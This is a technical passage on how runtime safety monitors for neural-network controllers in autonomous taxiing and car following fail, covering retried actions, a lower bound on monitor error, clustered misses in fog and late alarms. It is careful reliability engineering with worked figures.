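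To contain the true state throughout an hour, the region has to be larger than one that is only reliable at each step. For a single quantity whose errors follow a bell curve, an interval that misses the true value once in 100,000 steps extends 4.4 standard deviations either way. Extending it to 5.6 brings the chance of any miss within an hour below 0.001, so the stronger guarantee would reduce availability only slightly. However, this assumes that the bell curve holds for errors so rare that nobody has data on them, and a camera network that confuses a shadow with the centre line can be wrong by far more than 5.6 standard deviations. The region must also contain the true values of all quantities at once. Separate 95% intervals for 13 independent quantities contain the whole true state only 51% of the time.

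If a monitor tests each proposed action separately, instead of certifying a whole set, and the network may try again after a rejection, the chance that a dangerous action eventually passes can exceed the monitor's error rate on a single test. Wan and colleagues calculate that if a test passes 5% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, at least one dangerous action will pass with probability 40% in ten attempts and 92% in fifty. The guard for TaxiNet, which may discard ten pictures in a row before it aborts, has the same weakness when bad conditions persist but its decisions vary from picture to picture.

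They also prove a limit on every monitor with incomplete information. Consider an action that is safe in one state and dangerous in another, such as driving on when the road is clear and when fog hides a pedestrian. Let δ be the total variation distance between the observations that the two states produce, α the monitor's risk in the dangerous state, and β the probability that it withholds the action in the safe one. Then α + β + δ ≥ 1. If the observations are nearly the same, with δ = 0.1, keeping α at 0.001 requires the monitor to withhold the action at least 89.9% of the time on a clear road. Better software can't lower this minimum. The designers can show in advance that the dangerous state never occurs, restrict the car to actions that are safe in both states, such as driving slowly, or accept frequent use of the fallback.

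### Errors that come in episodes

Misses on successive camera images tend to cluster, and researchers studied the same effect in control software long before that software contained neural networks. *Dependability models for iterative software considering correlation between successive inputs* (Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico, 1995) models the effect and allows for repeated failures that are harmless singly but together end a mission. *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software* (Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues) also defines failure over successive runs, because the controlled system can usually tolerate a short burst of errors. Failures can cluster because successive inputs are similar, but also, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), because a first failure can corrupt the program's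 stored data and make the next one more likely.

An example with fog shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a monitor checks ten inputs a second and misses 1 in 100,000 on average. The system survives two misses in a row but not three. The table compares three ways the same average can arise. Each fog lasts ten minutes, or 6,000 inputs, and the monitor misses nothing in clear air.

| How the misses occur | Chance of any miss in an hour | Chance of three in a row in an hour |
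|---|---|---|
| Independently | 30% | 4 in 100 billion |
| Only in fog, where the monitor misses every input | 7 in 100,000 | 7 in 100,000 |
| Only in fog, where the monitor misses half of the inputs | 14 in 100,000 | 14 in 100,000 |

In the second row, fog fills 1/100,000 of the operating time, so one fog occurs about every 16,700 hours and few missions encounter it. A designer who assumes that errors are independent would overestimate the chance of a miss by a factor of more than 4,000, but underestimate the chance of three in a row by a factor of about two million. Whether using the per-step rate leads to an overestimate or an underestimate of the risk therefore depends on whether one error is enough to cause harm.

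The average is also useless to people in the fog, because their monitor misses every input. The monitors of all other cars in the valley that use the same software do too.

The average miss rate is not a valid αₜ in the theorem of Wan and colleagues, because each αₜ has to hold after every history. After five minutes of foggy pictures, for example, the monitor in the second row is almost certain to be wrong. The sum over steps is therefore useful only if the monitor is reliable in the worst conditions that can occur. A designer can measure a rate for each condition, as Watson and colleagues did for bright and dark taxiways, but then also needs to know how often each condition occurs and how long it lasts.

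The version with a region for the whole mission avoids per-step rates, as does *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, which calibrates on whole runs. Calibration on whole runs has the same limit here as it did for the TaxiNet shields. Wan and colleagues also warn that a region calibrated with one controller may not hold for another.

### Alarms that come too late

A correct but late alarm has the same effect as a series of misses. In the car example, a 0.2-second delay uses up the whole tolerance of a car at the edge of the "safer" level.

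Methods that make a monitor more accurate often add delay. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm only when two of the last three pictures look bad. If each picture causes a false alarm with probability 5%, independently, this rule reduces the false alarm rate to 0.7%. But after a sudden fault the alarm comes at least one cycle later, and the follower loses about 3.8 metres if the leader is braking. If a dirty lens spoils every picture in the same way, the rule doesn't improve accuracy but still delays the alarm.

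Al-Eryani, who studies learned control of mobile phone networks, makes a similar point about estimators that read several measurements. An estimator that uses the last L samples determines the state as it was L − 1 steps earlier. This lag adds to the switching time, and the system must stay within the set of states from which the fallback can recover throughout the total delay. With ten samples at 0.1 seconds, the lag is 0.9 seconds. One more cycle for the switch brings the reaction time to 1 second and increases the gap that the follower needs from 3.8 to 38.8 metres. Setting the alarm threshold for fewer false alarms uses up the same margin, because the monitor then waits until the system is closer to the boundary.

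The share of late alarms depends on the gap as well as on the detector. At a gap of 20 metres the follower can tolerate a detection delay of about 0.4 seconds, and at 40 metres about 0.9 seconds. A detector that takes between 0.5 and 0.8 seconds is therefore always late at 20 metres and always in time at 40. Besides measuring the delays, a designer has to know the gaps at which the network usually drives, or force it to keep a minimum gap.

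These calculations all assume that errors have a rate or a limit, but errors chosen by an adversary have no rate. As Al-Eryani argues, the guarantee then depends on whether the measurements that can still be trusted determine the part of the state that matters for safety.
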